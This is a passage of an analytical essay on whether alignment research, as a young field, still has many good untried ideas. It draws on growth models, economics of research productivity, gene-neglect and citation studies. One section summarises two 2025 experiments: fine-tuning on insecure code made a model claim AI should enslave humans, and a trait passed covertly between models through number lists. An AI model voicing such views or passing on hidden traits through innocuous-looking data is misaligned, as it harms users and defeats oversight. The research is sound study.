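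The most serious problem for this argument is that the estimators miss ideas that current researchers would never choose. AE Studio's brain-based methods, for example, may have had almost no chance of appearing in the sample, and nothing in the sample would show that they were missing. Even a perfect count of past projects would be a better guide to what the current community might eventually try than to everything that someone could try.

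### Idea spaces that grow

So far $N$ has stayed fixed, but a successful idea often makes new ones possible. Nobody could propose ways to improve an interpretability method before the method existed. If each result opens new directions, the number of untried ones can grow while researchers work through them.

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models economic growth in which new ideas come from combining old ones. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of innovation, gives an example using pairs. $A$ ideas can form $A(A-1)/2$ different pairs, so 100 ideas give 4,950. Most pairs are useless (the essay's example is chicken ice cream), but if 1% of them work, the 100 ideas produce 49 new ones. The resulting 149 ideas give 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and testing those produces about 61 more ideas.

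The number of new pairs to test stays small for a few rounds and then grows very quickly, reaching 1.6 million in the fifth round and 153 million in the sixth. If each test cost a million dollars, the entire US GDP of 2020 would have paid for 21 million tests. From the sixth round on, the number of possible ideas no longer limits progress. Tsur and Zemel (2006) restate the model in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* and likewise find that growth depends on how much an economy can spend on turning possible ideas into useful ones.

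A field with 1,800 tests could try all 1,770 pairs from a stock of 60 ideas. With ten times as many tests, it could try every pair from only about 190 ideas. If new directions come from combining old ones, alignment researchers can't have tested more than a small fraction of the possibilities, and neither could ten times as many researchers.

Fields of every size have left most combinations of their ideas untried, even physics and chemistry, which have had far more people and time than small, young fields. Since this is equally true of a field of 600 people and a field of 600,000, it can't be a reason to expect unusually many opportunities in the smaller one.

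The essay's example also assumes that 1% of pairs always work, but as the essay points out, that share may not be constant, and useful combinations could become rarer as the number of combinations grows. Researchers also don't test combinations blindly. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) treats new ideas as draws from a probability distribution and lets the number of draws grow combinatorially. According to the essay, this assumes that people can sort through all the combinations at no cost and then spend money only on promising ones. The essay compares this with the mathematician Henri Poincaré's account of his own work, in which useless combinations mostly never came to mind. If alignment researchers can do something like this, we can infer little about how many good combinations they missed from the thousands they never tested.

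*The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2014) models a different way for a space to grow, using an urn of coloured balls in which each colour stands for a possible idea. At each step someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with $\rho$ extra balls of the same colour, so used ideas become more likely to come up again. If the colour has never come up before, they also add $\nu+1$ balls in colours not yet in the urn, which stand for the ideas that the new one has made possible.

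Each first trial removes one colour from the untried ones and adds $\nu+1$ to them. If the urn begins with $N_0$ colours and people have drawn $D$ different ones, the number still untried is $N_0+\nu D$. Unless $\nu$ is zero, exploration makes the backlog longer. After $t$ draws, the chance that the next colour is new is

$$\frac{N_0+\nu D}{N_0+\rho t+(\nu+1)D}$$

which is a case of the formula in *Twitter as an innovation process with damping effect*, a later paper on urns of this kind.

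If an urn begins with 100 colours, with $\nu=1$ and $\rho=2$, about 315 colours will have been drawn after 1,800 draws. About 415 others will not yet have been drawn, more than four times as many as at the start. But the chance that the next draw is a new colour will have fallen from 100% to about 10%, because most of the balls in the urn will be copies of colours already drawn.

When $\rho$ is greater than $\nu$, as here, the rate of new ideas always falls over time even though the supply has no limit. The urn holds more ideas than ever, but people mostly repeat what they already know, so an observer who saw only the draws might wrongly conclude that ideas were running out. A slowdown in new alignment directions would therefore be weak evidence that researchers had used up the good ones. The Chao1 estimate makes no sense for this urn, because it estimates a fixed total and the urn's total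 keeps growing.

The evidence for the urn model comes from activities other than research. Tria and colleagues tested it on words in texts, songs that people played online, edits to Wikipedia pages and tags on a bookmarking site. In all four, the rate of novelties fell roughly as the model predicts. In the data sets where they could group items by theme, novelties on related themes also came in clusters, as expected if one novelty leads to another. But a researcher trying a new direction risks a year or more, while a listener trying a new song risks a few minutes, so $\nu$ and $\rho$ could be very different in alignment. The model also doesn't distinguish good ideas from poor ones, and a new result might open ten further directions that aren't worth pursuing.

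### What a small number of tests can prove

If searching an idea space means testing every direction in it, a field that has run 1,800 tests cannot have searched a space with more than 1,800 distinct directions. This is true however researchers choose directions and whether or not they coordinate. If results open new directions, nearly any field will have some it hasn't tested.

People who make the argument usually want the stronger conclusion that researchers must have missed good directions. If there are $G$ good directions, 1,800 tests must leave at least $G-1{,}800$ of them untried, so the size of the field proves this by itself only if there are more than 1,800 *good* directions. Nobody has offered evidence for a number like that. If there are 200, researchers had enough tests to try each of them nine times. They may still have missed most of them, but only because they crowded into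 the same directions or chose badly.

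## What changes as a field ages

Researchers tend to use up the easier and more rewarding problems first, which gives young fields an advantage. If this depletion is strong, a year of work should yield more in a young field than in an old one, even when both have thousands of untried directions left.

The best data on depletion come from economics. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared how fast various things improve with how many people work on improving them. They define research productivity as

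$$\text{research productivity}=\frac{\text{growth rate}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}$$

The effective number of researchers is the amount spent on research divided by a skilled worker's wage. Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity is constant, so that a fixed effective number of researchers can sustain the same percentage growth forever. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity was falling almost everywhere.

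Their best-known case is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated the number of researchers by adding up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers and dividing it by the average income of men with college degrees. The result depends on whose spending counts as chip research, but even their most conservative definition gives an eightfold fall in research productivity between 1971 and 2014.

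The working paper has similar figures for crops, medicine and the US economy:

| What researchers improved | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | up 18 times | down 18 times |
| Corn yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | up 23 times | down 52 times |
| Cotton yields (including crop protection) | 1969–2009 | up 1.7 times | up 1.7 times |
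| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | up 9 times | down 5 times |
| Cancer survival (all publications) | 1975–2006 | up 3.5 times | down 1.2 times |
| Breast cancer survival (clinical trials) | 1975–2006 | up 16 times | down 23 times |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930s–2000s | up 23 times | down 41 times |

Bloom and colleagues' estimates of research productivity vary a lot. Productivity rose for cotton. For all cancers, it hardly changed when they measured research effort by publications, but fell about fivefold when they counted only clinical trials.

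In cancer research, productivity rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it began to fall. Between 1985 and 2006, the gain from each published clinical trial dropped from more than eight years of life per 100,000 people to just over one. Bloom and colleagues suggest that, at least in some areas, ideas may get easier to find before they get harder. So the youngest fields may not be the most productive, and alignment could be either before or past its peak productivity.

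### Whether new lines of research make up for old ones

A field need not slow down as each line of research is depleted if new lines keep replacing the old, as when electric power followed steam and semiconductors came later. Bloom and colleagues test this with the extreme assumption that nobody can improve existing kinds of product, so all growth comes from inventing new kinds. Research productivity for the whole economy, which fell 41-fold, then measures how easily researchers find new kinds of product. On that evidence, new lines haven't appeared fast enough to keep pace with the increase in research effort.

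Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the whole increase in research could have gone into improving existing products, while the number of people looking for new kinds of product stayed the same. In that case, the search for new kinds might be as productive as ever. They consider this unlikely, partly because no growth model they know of predicts it.

In a small research field, it seems less far-fetched that progress per researcher could fall while new agendas remained as easy to find as before. If most newcomers to alignment join established agendas, the number of people looking for new ones may hardly have grown, and the fall could be confined to the popular agendas. Bloom and colleagues' data can't rule this out, because they cover products and industries, not the choices of individual researchers.

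### What the figures measure

Research productivity measures the effort needed for a given percentage of growth, not the number of good ideas that remain. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises output by a constant percentage, and they acknowledge that a title about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve would have been more accurate.

*Draft for comment*, an essay written for the website Roots of Progress, explains how odd Bloom and colleagues' definition of productivity can look from outside economics. In its example, a company has five salespeople who each sell $1 million a year, and the next year it has ten who each sell the same amount. Sales have doubled, and each salesperson has done as well as before. But if sales had also doubled the year before, the growth rate is unchanged while the sales team is twice as large, so "sales productivity" under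 this definition has halved.

The choice of unit makes a large difference for chips. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. The number added each year grew by the same factor, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, so each researcher added about 160,000 times as many transistors a year by the end. Economists have reason to prefer percentages because they want to explain steady percentage growth in incomes. But Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, asks why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark, which is a fair question for anyone applying the result to a research field. Alignment has no equivalent of transistors per chip, and a researcher choosing a project wants to know how many good ones are left, which neither unit measures.

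### Patents, markets and people

Patents come closer to a count of ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, matched US patents to census records of private firms from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose over the period. They fell among publicly listed firms, which may be why earlier researchers, who often had data only on such firms, saw a decline. But even among listed firms, "breakthrough" patents per dollar rose. These are patents whose text differs from earlier ones and resembles later ones.

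Fort and colleagues also estimated how a firm's patenting changes with its research spending. At the start of the period, a firm that spent 10% more typically went on to get about 2.5% more patents. By the mid-2010s, it got about 4.7% more. The estimates show diminishing returns at both dates, since doubling the budget went with far less than twice as many patents, but the returns diminished less at the end. The estimates don't prove that the spending caused the patents.

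If ideas are no scarcer, economic growth must have weakened for some other reason. Fort and colleagues found no decline in how much each patent adds to growth. Firms whose patents increased faster also raised their sales per worker faster, and the relationship was at least as strong in the later years. The decline was in the growth that remained after they accounted for patents. They suggest that firms may be gaining less than before from other firms' ideas, so there could still be a kind of depletion that patent counts miss.

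Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay based on a 2025 draft of the same study, blames markets. Plant breeders could produce better seeds every year, but yields would stagnate if farmers didn't buy them. The essay reports that firms now obtain three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977, although the stock market values the average patent less. It also cites evidence that less productive firms have been gaining market share, but doesn't settle on an explanation.

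Alignment has a similar gap between finding an idea and using it. AI companies might ignore a good method because it is expensive or slows a product down. Someone who judged alignment research only by how safely companies' products behave could then wrongly conclude that the field had run out of ideas, when companies just weren't using the ones it had.

Fort and colleagues warn that patents cover only some ideas, and that the unpatented ones could be more important for growth and harder to find. A count of what firms have found also doesn't show what is left. Firms may be finding more ideas because many remain, or because better tools let them find ideas that have become scarcer.

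*Draft for comment* emphasizes that progress depends on the tools and knowledge people have for finding ideas, as well as on the supply of easy ones. Progress wasn't fastest in prehistory, when all the easy ideas were still available, because people had few tools and little knowledge to search with. The same argument is a reason to be less optimistic about very young fields. Their easy problems are still unsolved, but they may lack the methods that would make those problems easy.

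Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, partly agree with Fort and colleagues. They find that the return on an extra dollar of research in US manufacturing roughly doubled between the 1970s and the 2010s, but they think research also became obsolete faster as rivals replaced each other's products. Firms could then find valuable ideas as easily as ever but add little to lasting growth. Faster obsolescence would matter in alignment too, where a finding about one generation of models may not hold for the next. Some directions would need testing again, and counting researcher-years would overstate the value of past effort.

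Research productivity may also have fallen because the average researcher became less able. The share of the US labour force working in research tripled after the 1960s (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024, *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*). If the people best suited to research were already doing it, the newcomers would be less able on average. Ekerdt and Wu estimated the size of this effect from earnings. People who left research had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers who come close to choosing other work are less able than the typical researcher. Ekerdt and Wu's model implies that average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mostly because many more people went to college.

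Bloom and colleagues' figure for the economy fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, or halved three times. A 49% fall in ability could account for one of those halvings. This comparison is rough because Bloom and colleagues measure effort by pay, and so already give less weight to lower-paid researchers. They concede, though, that the average graduate whose wage they use may also have become less able.

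Ekerdt and Wu call this a transitional effect because it should stop once the share of workers in research stops growing. Separating it from permanent depletion makes the long-run growth rate in their model 1.85 times as high. Alignment is in the middle of such an expansion, but it is hard to say whether average ability is rising or falling. The first alignment researchers joined when there were few jobs and little money, which selected for interest at least as much as for skill. Later applicants have had to compete for places, so the average could have risen.

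### When an extra year of work counts for more

These disputes leave open how quickly the value of research falls with accumulated effort. A common rule of thumb is that returns are logarithmic. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a law of this kind in *Scientific Progress* (1978), and the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt took it up in 2014 as a way to compare the value of work in different fields. Each doubling of a field's total effort $E$ brings the same amount of progress $V$:

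$$V=k\ln E,\qquad \frac{dV}{dE}=\frac{k}{E}$$

The constant $k$ sets how much progress a field makes each time its total effort doubles. The second formula gives the value of one more researcher-year, which is inversely proportional to the effort so far. A field with 3,600 researcher-years behind it needs another 3,600 to double its total, while a field with 360,000 needs another 360,000. If a doubling brings equal progress in both fields, one more researcher-year adds 100 times as much progress in the field with the smaller total.

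The growth model that Bloom and colleagues use leads to the same law. In that model, research productivity falls as the technology level $A$ rises:

$$\text{growth rate of }A=\alpha A^{-\beta}\times\text{researchers}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\beta$ measures how strongly past progress makes further progress harder. Adding up the growth over time shows that $A^{\beta}$ rises in proportion to total effort, once that effort is large compared with the field's starting point. Each doubling of total effort therefore multiplies $A$ by $2^{1/\beta}$. Bloom and colleagues estimate $\beta$ at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the US economy. At those values, doubling total effort would multiply chip density by 32 but raise the economy's productivity by only about 23%.

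Chips have the weakest diminishing returns of any case for which Bloom and colleagues estimate clearly falling productivity, even though they are the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find. Their research productivity fell quickly because chip makers increased their effort quickly. Depletion therefore depends on how much work people have done in a field, and the field's age in years is a poor guide to it.

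It also means the factor of 100 holds only between fields with the same $k$. In percentage terms, $k$ equals $1/\beta$, so it is 17 times as large for chips as for the whole economy. A difference that large would cancel most of the advantage of a smaller total. Nobody has estimated $k$ for alignment, and it isn't obvious what the units would be.

At McAleese's growth rate, alignment's total effort doubles every 3.6 years, so under the rule the value of an extra researcher-year halves in that time. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in the US economy halves about every 13 years. Alignment could therefore lose much of the advantage of its youth within a decade. The current value of an extra researcher-year is also uncertain, because estimates of alignment's total effort run from 1,900 to 17,300 researcher-years, and the value is nine times as high at the low estimate as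 at the high one.

The formula can't be right for the very beginning of a field. As $E$ approaches zero, the value of another year becomes infinite, which implausibly implies that the first person to work on a subject could achieve more in the first week than everyone else in the next century. Early work often produces tools that become useful only later, as the rise in cancer research productivity until the 1980s may illustrate. The law of logarithmic returns is therefore least reliable for directions that nobody has worked on, which is where it predicts the highest returns.

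It can also fail for all-or-nothing problems. Suppose a problem is known to take exactly 10,000 researcher-years and gives no benefit until someone solves it. All those years are equally necessary, so the first is worth no more than the last.

The law partly holds when a problem's difficulty is uncertain, as Cotton-Barratt argued. Suppose a problem could take anything from 100 to a million researcher-years, with a 25% chance for each tenfold range. Estimated at the start, the chance that a given researcher-year solves it is about 1 in 33,000 after 3,600 researcher-years and 1 in 3.3 million after 360,000. The ratio is 100, as before. But if those years have already passed without success, the problem isn't one of the easier ones, so the chances become about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 370,000, and the ratio drops to 18.

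Even where the law holds, it describes an average year of work and reveals little about whether one particular neglected idea is good.

### Less to learn, and newcomers to learn it

People may also be able to contribute sooner in a young field. In a 2009 study, the economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors were getting older by the time of their first patent and were working in larger teams. He attributed this to the burden of knowledge, meaning that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. In his account, people cope partly by specialising, and specialists then need colleagues who know the rest.

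This explanation competes with Ekerdt and Wu's. In an appendix to the later version of their study, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) compare US inventors by the decade of their first patent, using only patents from the first ten years of each career. Those who started in the 2010s received roughly 40% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjustment for the year. Ekerdt and Wu take this as a sign of lower ability, but they say a growing burden of knowledge, which would leave equally able newcomers with more to learn, could explain part of it.

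The only evidence from AI among these measures is indirect. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, a blog post, tracks papers in selected AI journals from 1983 to 2023 and finds that average team size and the average number of citations per paper both grew. Both trends fit a rising burden of knowledge, but teams could also have grown because experiments need more engineering or because laboratories list more people as authors. Neither measure shows how many good ideas an hour of work produces.

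So far, alignment researchers seem to need little background knowledge to reach the frontier of their field. Most respondents to AE Studio's survey were newcomers, yet nearly a fifth were helping to lead an organisation. A similar pattern would be hard to find in particle physics. Researchers who reach the frontier sooner can spend more of their time testing ideas.

Newcomers may also be more willing to try new ideas. Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya tested this in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, using the text of nearly all biomedical papers published since 1946. They treated words and phrases that had recently entered the literature as signs of new ideas, and found that papers by younger researchers were more likely to use them. Papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author, usually the head of the laboratory, were the most likely to do so.

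This is only partly good news for alignment. The field has many young researchers but, as MATS Research found, too few senior people to supervise them, so the most adventurous combination of young researchers and senior supervisors is in short supply. Packalen and Bhattacharya's measure also counts the *uptake* of ideas that others have already published. If a thousand young researchers all adopted the newest method, they would score very well on this measure while leaving most of the idea space as unexplored as before.

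Counting the ideas that have been tested can overstate how well a field has been explored when its researchers are inexperienced. A newcomer may try a good idea, get the details wrong and report that it doesn't work. Later researchers then avoid the idea because it looks explored, though nobody has tested it properly. In a field with few experienced people to notice such mistakes, some of the best remaining directions may be ones that others appear to have ruled out.

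### How young is alignment, really?

Alignment researchers didn't start from nothing. They train and study neural networks with methods that machine learning researchers developed over decades, and the burden of knowledge in machine learning is partly theirs as well. This matters for the calculation of returns. If their work builds on 20,000 researcher-years of relevant machine learning in addition to 3,600 of their own, the total is 23,600, and an extra year is worth less than a sixth of what the smaller figure implies. (The 20,000 is only for illustration.)

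How much older work to count when estimating a field's age depends on the research direction. Making image classifiers robust to small changes in a picture is an old and busy area, whatever it is called. There is far less earlier work on whether language models behave differently when they detect signs that they are being tested, because earlier models couldn't detect such signs. One field can contain both directions, so a single figure for its age will mislead some of the people working in it.

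New models keep some parts of the field young, since each generation can do things that nobody could study in the last. Competent people have had little time to take up the directions that a new model has just made possible, and Li's three-year rule gives no reason to distrust those directions. New models would open them up even if alignment were a large field, though a large field would probably work through the obvious experiments sooner.

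Two experiments from 2025 suggest how much was still easy to discover. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, and some said that AI systems should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the insecure code alone didn't explain it.

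The basic discovery didn't require a large laboratory, because the training was cheap. OpenAI charged about $25 per million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. If each example had 400 tokens, one pass through all 6,000 examples would have cost about $60. The whole project cost much more, because the researchers ran many variations and checks and spent months on it.

The second experiment studied traits that pass between models through seemingly unrelated data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write long lists of numbers. They removed everything but the numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The effect usually vanished when the two models were copies of different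 originals.

These results support different parts of the case for youth. OpenAI began letting customers train GPT-4o in August 2024, about six months before *Emergent Misalignment* appeared, so that experiment mostly shows how quickly new tools create new opportunities. Subliminal learning is better evidence that older directions remain unexplored. Cloud and colleagues also produced a version of it in small networks that recognise handwritten digits, which researchers had been able to train for decades. Researchers in a crowded field had the means to find the effect and apparently didn't, so its discovery depended partly on the questions alignment researchers ask, and not only on how few of them there are.

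Two successes are weak evidence that a typical untried idea is promising. Owain Evans, Jan Betley and Anna Sztyber-Betley co-wrote both papers, so the results may reflect unusual skill in choosing experiments. Researchers also rarely publish cheap experiments that find nothing, so readers can't tell from the two papers how many attempts researchers made. If they made 20 attempts of this kind to get two striking results, a newcomer with a similar idea has perhaps a 10% chance of getting one, compared with 0.1% if they made 2,000.

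## Whether large, old fields have covered their topics

If size and age largely determined how well researchers cover a field's ideas, large, old fields would have few gaps. This is hard to check in most fields because nobody has a list of the ideas researchers could have tried. Human genetics is an exception because the Human Genome Project, which ended in 2003, gave biologists a nearly complete list of the roughly 19,000 protein-coding genes, and public databases record which papers discuss which genes.

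### A field with a list of its topics

Most research on human genes concerns only about 2,000 of the 19,000. To find out why, *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) combined 36 sources of data on genes and the papers about them. It found that researchers had mostly stayed with the genes they knew first. Genes that had appeared in a paper by 1991 make up 16% of the total but accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. The order of popularity had also changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between papers published up to 2010 and papers from 2011 to 2015 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship).

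Twenty-seven percent of genes had never had a full publication, although they often appeared in studies that measured most of the genome at once. Biologists have published many more papers than there are genes, so if they had chosen genes at random, they would have missed almost none.

The share of genes with at least a few papers of their own was growing by about the same amount each year. Stoeger and colleagues extended that trend and estimated that studying all genes sufficiently would take at least five more decades.

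The same pattern appears within the protein kinases, a single gene family that many drug companies care about. Kinases are enzymes that control other proteins by attaching phosphate to them. Biologists published a full catalogue of the 518 human kinases in 2002. In *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade*, Isserlin, Bader and colleagues (2011) counted about 80,000 publications on kinases up to 2002 and about 120,000 from then until 2009. The 50 most popular kinases of 2002 accounted for 84% of the earlier publications, 77% of those from 2003 to 2008 and 74% of those from 2009. The 300 least popular accounted for 5% in 2009.

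Even with a complete list of topics, and more papers published in seven years than in the previous fifty, researchers shifted only about a tenth of their attention away from the topics they already favoured. The three kinases that gained most in popularity were ones that geneticists had recently linked to diseases.

Neglected kinases aren't necessarily unexplored, though. If the bottom 300 received 5% of all 120,000 later publications, they had about 20 each, compared with roughly 1,800 for each of the top 50. Twenty papers could well be a fair test. The 27% of genes without a full publication are more comparable to unexplored research directions.

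### Why researchers left so many genes alone

Biologists may have looked at the neglected genes and correctly decided that they didn't matter. Stoeger and colleagues tested other explanations by training a statistical model to predict how many papers each gene had from 430 physical, chemical and biological features. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the real numbers, and just 15 of the features did nearly as well (0.61). These include the length of the gene, how much RNA and protein cells make from it, and whether the protein repels water. Many of them affected how easily biologists could study a gene with the methods of the 1980s and 1990s.

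Some of the 15 features, such as how badly people tolerate mutations in a gene, could also be signs of the gene's importance, so the model doesn't prove that convenience alone guided the choice of genes. But when Stoeger and colleagues predicted how much the US National Institutes of Health had spent on each gene, including thousands of known links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only from 0.70 to 0.73.

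The old obstacles to studying neglected genes have mostly gone. For 83% of the genes that never had a full publication, some data already exist that could help a biologist plan an experiment. C1orf106 is one gene that was neglected for too long. It has the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease, and it turned up unusually often in experiments that compare the activity of genes. Nobody followed it up until shortly before 2018, when experiments showed that it helps to stabilise the junctions between cells.

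The tools available seem to strongly affect which topics researchers study. In the mid-1990s biologists discovered about 30 nuclear receptors, proteins that switch genes on or off in response to hormones and similar molecules. All of them looked like possible drug targets, and companies tried to make a chemical that would activate or block each one, but they succeeded only for some. By 2009, good chemicals of this kind were on sale for all of the 19 most studied nuclear receptors, but for only 2 of the other 29. Isserlin and colleagues say they can't fully separate cause from correlation, but they note that interest in a receptor tended to rise when its chemical became available, and that before then nobody had reason to predict which receptors would become the most studied.

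As of 2009, biologists had often neglected a receptor because they had no tools to study it, rather than because they had found it unimportant.

Researchers also often pass over little-studied genes after an experiment has identified them. Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, looked at 148 studies that measured the activity of thousands of genes at once. The studies found significant changes in 18,295 genes, but their titles and abstracts named only 161, which were much better known than the typical gene. Later papers that cited the studies named 692 of the genes, also mostly well-known ones.

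Much of the drop from 18,295 genes to 161 is unsurprising, because an abstract has room for only a few names, and 161 genes is already about one per study. The 18,295 are also around 96% of all the genes on the list, so a change in at least one of 148 studies is little evidence that a gene matters. The researchers' choice of genes is more informative, because they could have named the ones with the strongest results regardless of fame, but they tended to name genes that other people had already written about.

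Richardson and colleagues then checked 45 proposed reasons for the choice and found that 33 were associated with it in at least one type of experiment. They couldn't tell when between the experiment and the paper the researchers dropped a gene. Fear of low impact is a poor reason to avoid less popular genes, because since 2001 papers on them have typically been cited more than papers on popular genes. But that comparison covers only the neglected genes that researchers chose to write about, which may be the most promising ones.

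This is a third explanation for why nobody is pursuing an idea, besides the two at the start of the alignment researcher's problem. People had come across these genes and had some evidence in their favour, but never tested them and may never have judged them poor candidates. Similarly, an alignment researcher could notice something odd in an experiment, mention it in an appendix, and go back to the main topic.

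### How accurately biologists choose

Biologists' choices of which genes to study still partly reflect the genes' importance. Stoeger and colleagues used two signs that a gene is important: people rarely carry mutations that disable it, or surveys of the whole genome have linked it to a human trait. Compared with the least studied genes, the most studied genes were three to five times as likely to show such signs, but they received about 13 times as much attention.

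Using attention to measure how important genes are would therefore exaggerate the difference between popular and neglected genes by a factor of about three or four. Popular genes are still more likely to matter, so ignoring attention completely would also be a mistake.

These figures can replace one of the invented numbers in the earlier model of how much neglect counts against an idea. Suppose that researchers have tried a share $s$ of all directions, and that the tried ones are $R$ times as likely to be good as the untried ones. If a share $p$ of all directions is good, and $u$ is the chance that an untried one is good, then

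$$p = sRu+(1-s)u,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u=\frac{p}{1-s+sR}$$

In the invented field, a tenth of the directions were good and $R$ was 6. With the values of $R$ from genetics, an untried direction is more likely to be good:

| Share of directions tried | Chance that an untried one is good, R = 3 | R = 5 | R = 6 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 7.1% | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

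If alignment researchers choose research directions about as well as biologists do and have tried a fifth of them, a newcomer should lower their estimate of the chance that an untried idea is good from 10% to between 5.6% and 7.1%. That reduction matters, but one good reason to expect the idea to work could easily outweigh it.

The biologists' figures have several limitations. They compare the most studied genes with the least studied, which isn't quite the same as comparing tried with untried. The two signs of importance are also imperfect. Some genes matter without showing either sign, and such mistakes usually make choices look less accurate than they were. Biologists also had advantages, such as decades of work on similar genes in mice, flies and yeast. When Stoeger and colleagues added the number of papers on the corresponding genes in other species, the correlation between the predicted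 and actual numbers of papers per gene rose to 0.87. Alignment researchers can study small models before large ones, but they have no comparable body of earlier work to guide their choices.

### Large fields compared with small ones

Genetics is a large field that has left many topics unstudied, but it is only one example. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) compared 241 subjects using 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014. It measured a subject's size by the number of papers published in it each year.

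"Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science" (Chu and Evans, 2021) ranked the 50 most cited papers in each subject and year, then compared the order with the following year's. The rank correlation between the two lists was typically 0.25 in a field with 1,000 new papers a year, meaning the order changed a lot, and 0.74 in a field with 100,000. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

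Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers who can't keep up with new papers may judge them by how they relate to famous ones, which makes it hard to publish anything that doesn't fit. Many new ideas arriving together may also compete for attention, so that none spreads through the field. Papers from 1980 that became some of the most cited in a small field took a median of nine years to get there. In the largest fields, the papers that got there at all did so in under a year, which suggests that an idea in a large field has little chance to win people over slowly.

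They also measured how many papers were disruptive, meaning that later papers cite them without citing the older work they were based on. The last column of this table multiplies the share of highly disruptive papers by the size of the field:

| Papers a year | More disruptive than not | In the top 5% for disruptiveness | Number in the top 5% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
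| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

A field with a hundred times as many papers produces about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. If disruptive papers are a fair sign of new directions, which is doubtful, large fields open more new directions in total but far fewer per paper. An extra researcher in a small field would then be more likely to open one, but the small field would still have explored less than the large one.

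Large fields also tend to be old, so these comparisons mix the two things that the argument about alignment needs to keep apart. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, tried to separate them with a regression that compares each subject with itself in other years. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{correlation of the top-50 lists}=0.091\,\log_{10}N+0.006\times\text{year}+\text{a constant for each subject}$$

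where $N$ is the number of papers published that year. Ten times as many papers raise the correlation by 0.09, and so do 15 years. The effect of size is almost the same (0.090) when the regression lets every calendar year have its own level.

A hundredfold increase in papers would therefore raise the correlation by about 0.18. The raw difference in correlation between fields of 1,000 and 100,000 papers was 0.49, so size by itself explains a little over a third of the difference. The rest comes from the passage of time and from lasting differences between subjects.

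The estimate for age is less reliable than the one for size. All subjects get one year older each calendar year, so the regression can't separate the effect of a field's maturing from changes that affected all of science at once. Online search, for example, may have led everyone to cite the same papers more often. Such changes could account for some or all of the 0.006 a year, in which case youth matters less than the comparison with 15 years suggests.

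It is also possible that settling on a set of core papers makes a field large, rather than the reverse. A small new field might explore many approaches until its researchers settle on a productive set, and this success might then attract more people. Chu and Evans say their analysis can't directly rule this out, but they doubt that a field's first set of core papers could be the best guide to exploration for many decades.

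If size causes the narrowing, alignment should already be narrowing quickly, because the three leading machine learning conferences accepted about ten times as many safety papers in 2026 as in 2023, even before counting NeurIPS. The regression implies that growth on that scale would entrench the list of favourites as much as 15 years of ageing. If the rival account is right, growth needn't stop alignment researchers from exploring as long as they haven't found a productive core, and many of them say the field still has no agreed methods.

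### Whether disruption scores can be trusted

The figures for disruptive papers depend on a measure that researchers have argued about for years. For any paper, let $F$ be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, $B$ the number that cite both, and $R$ the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. (This $R$ has nothing to do with the one in the formula for selection accuracy.) The disruption score is

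$$D=\frac{F-B}{F+B+R}$$

The CD index measures how disruptive a paper or patent is, on a scale from −1 to 1. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that the average score had fallen sharply since the mid-twentieth century. Many people took this as evidence that science was running out of new directions.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced the decline to papers that had no references in the database. For these papers, $B$ and $R$ are both zero, so a single citation gives the maximum score of 1. They checked a random sample of 100 such papers and found that 93 did have references, which were missing from the database. Such errors were more common for older papers. Excluding records without references almost eliminated the decline for papers and reduced it for patents.

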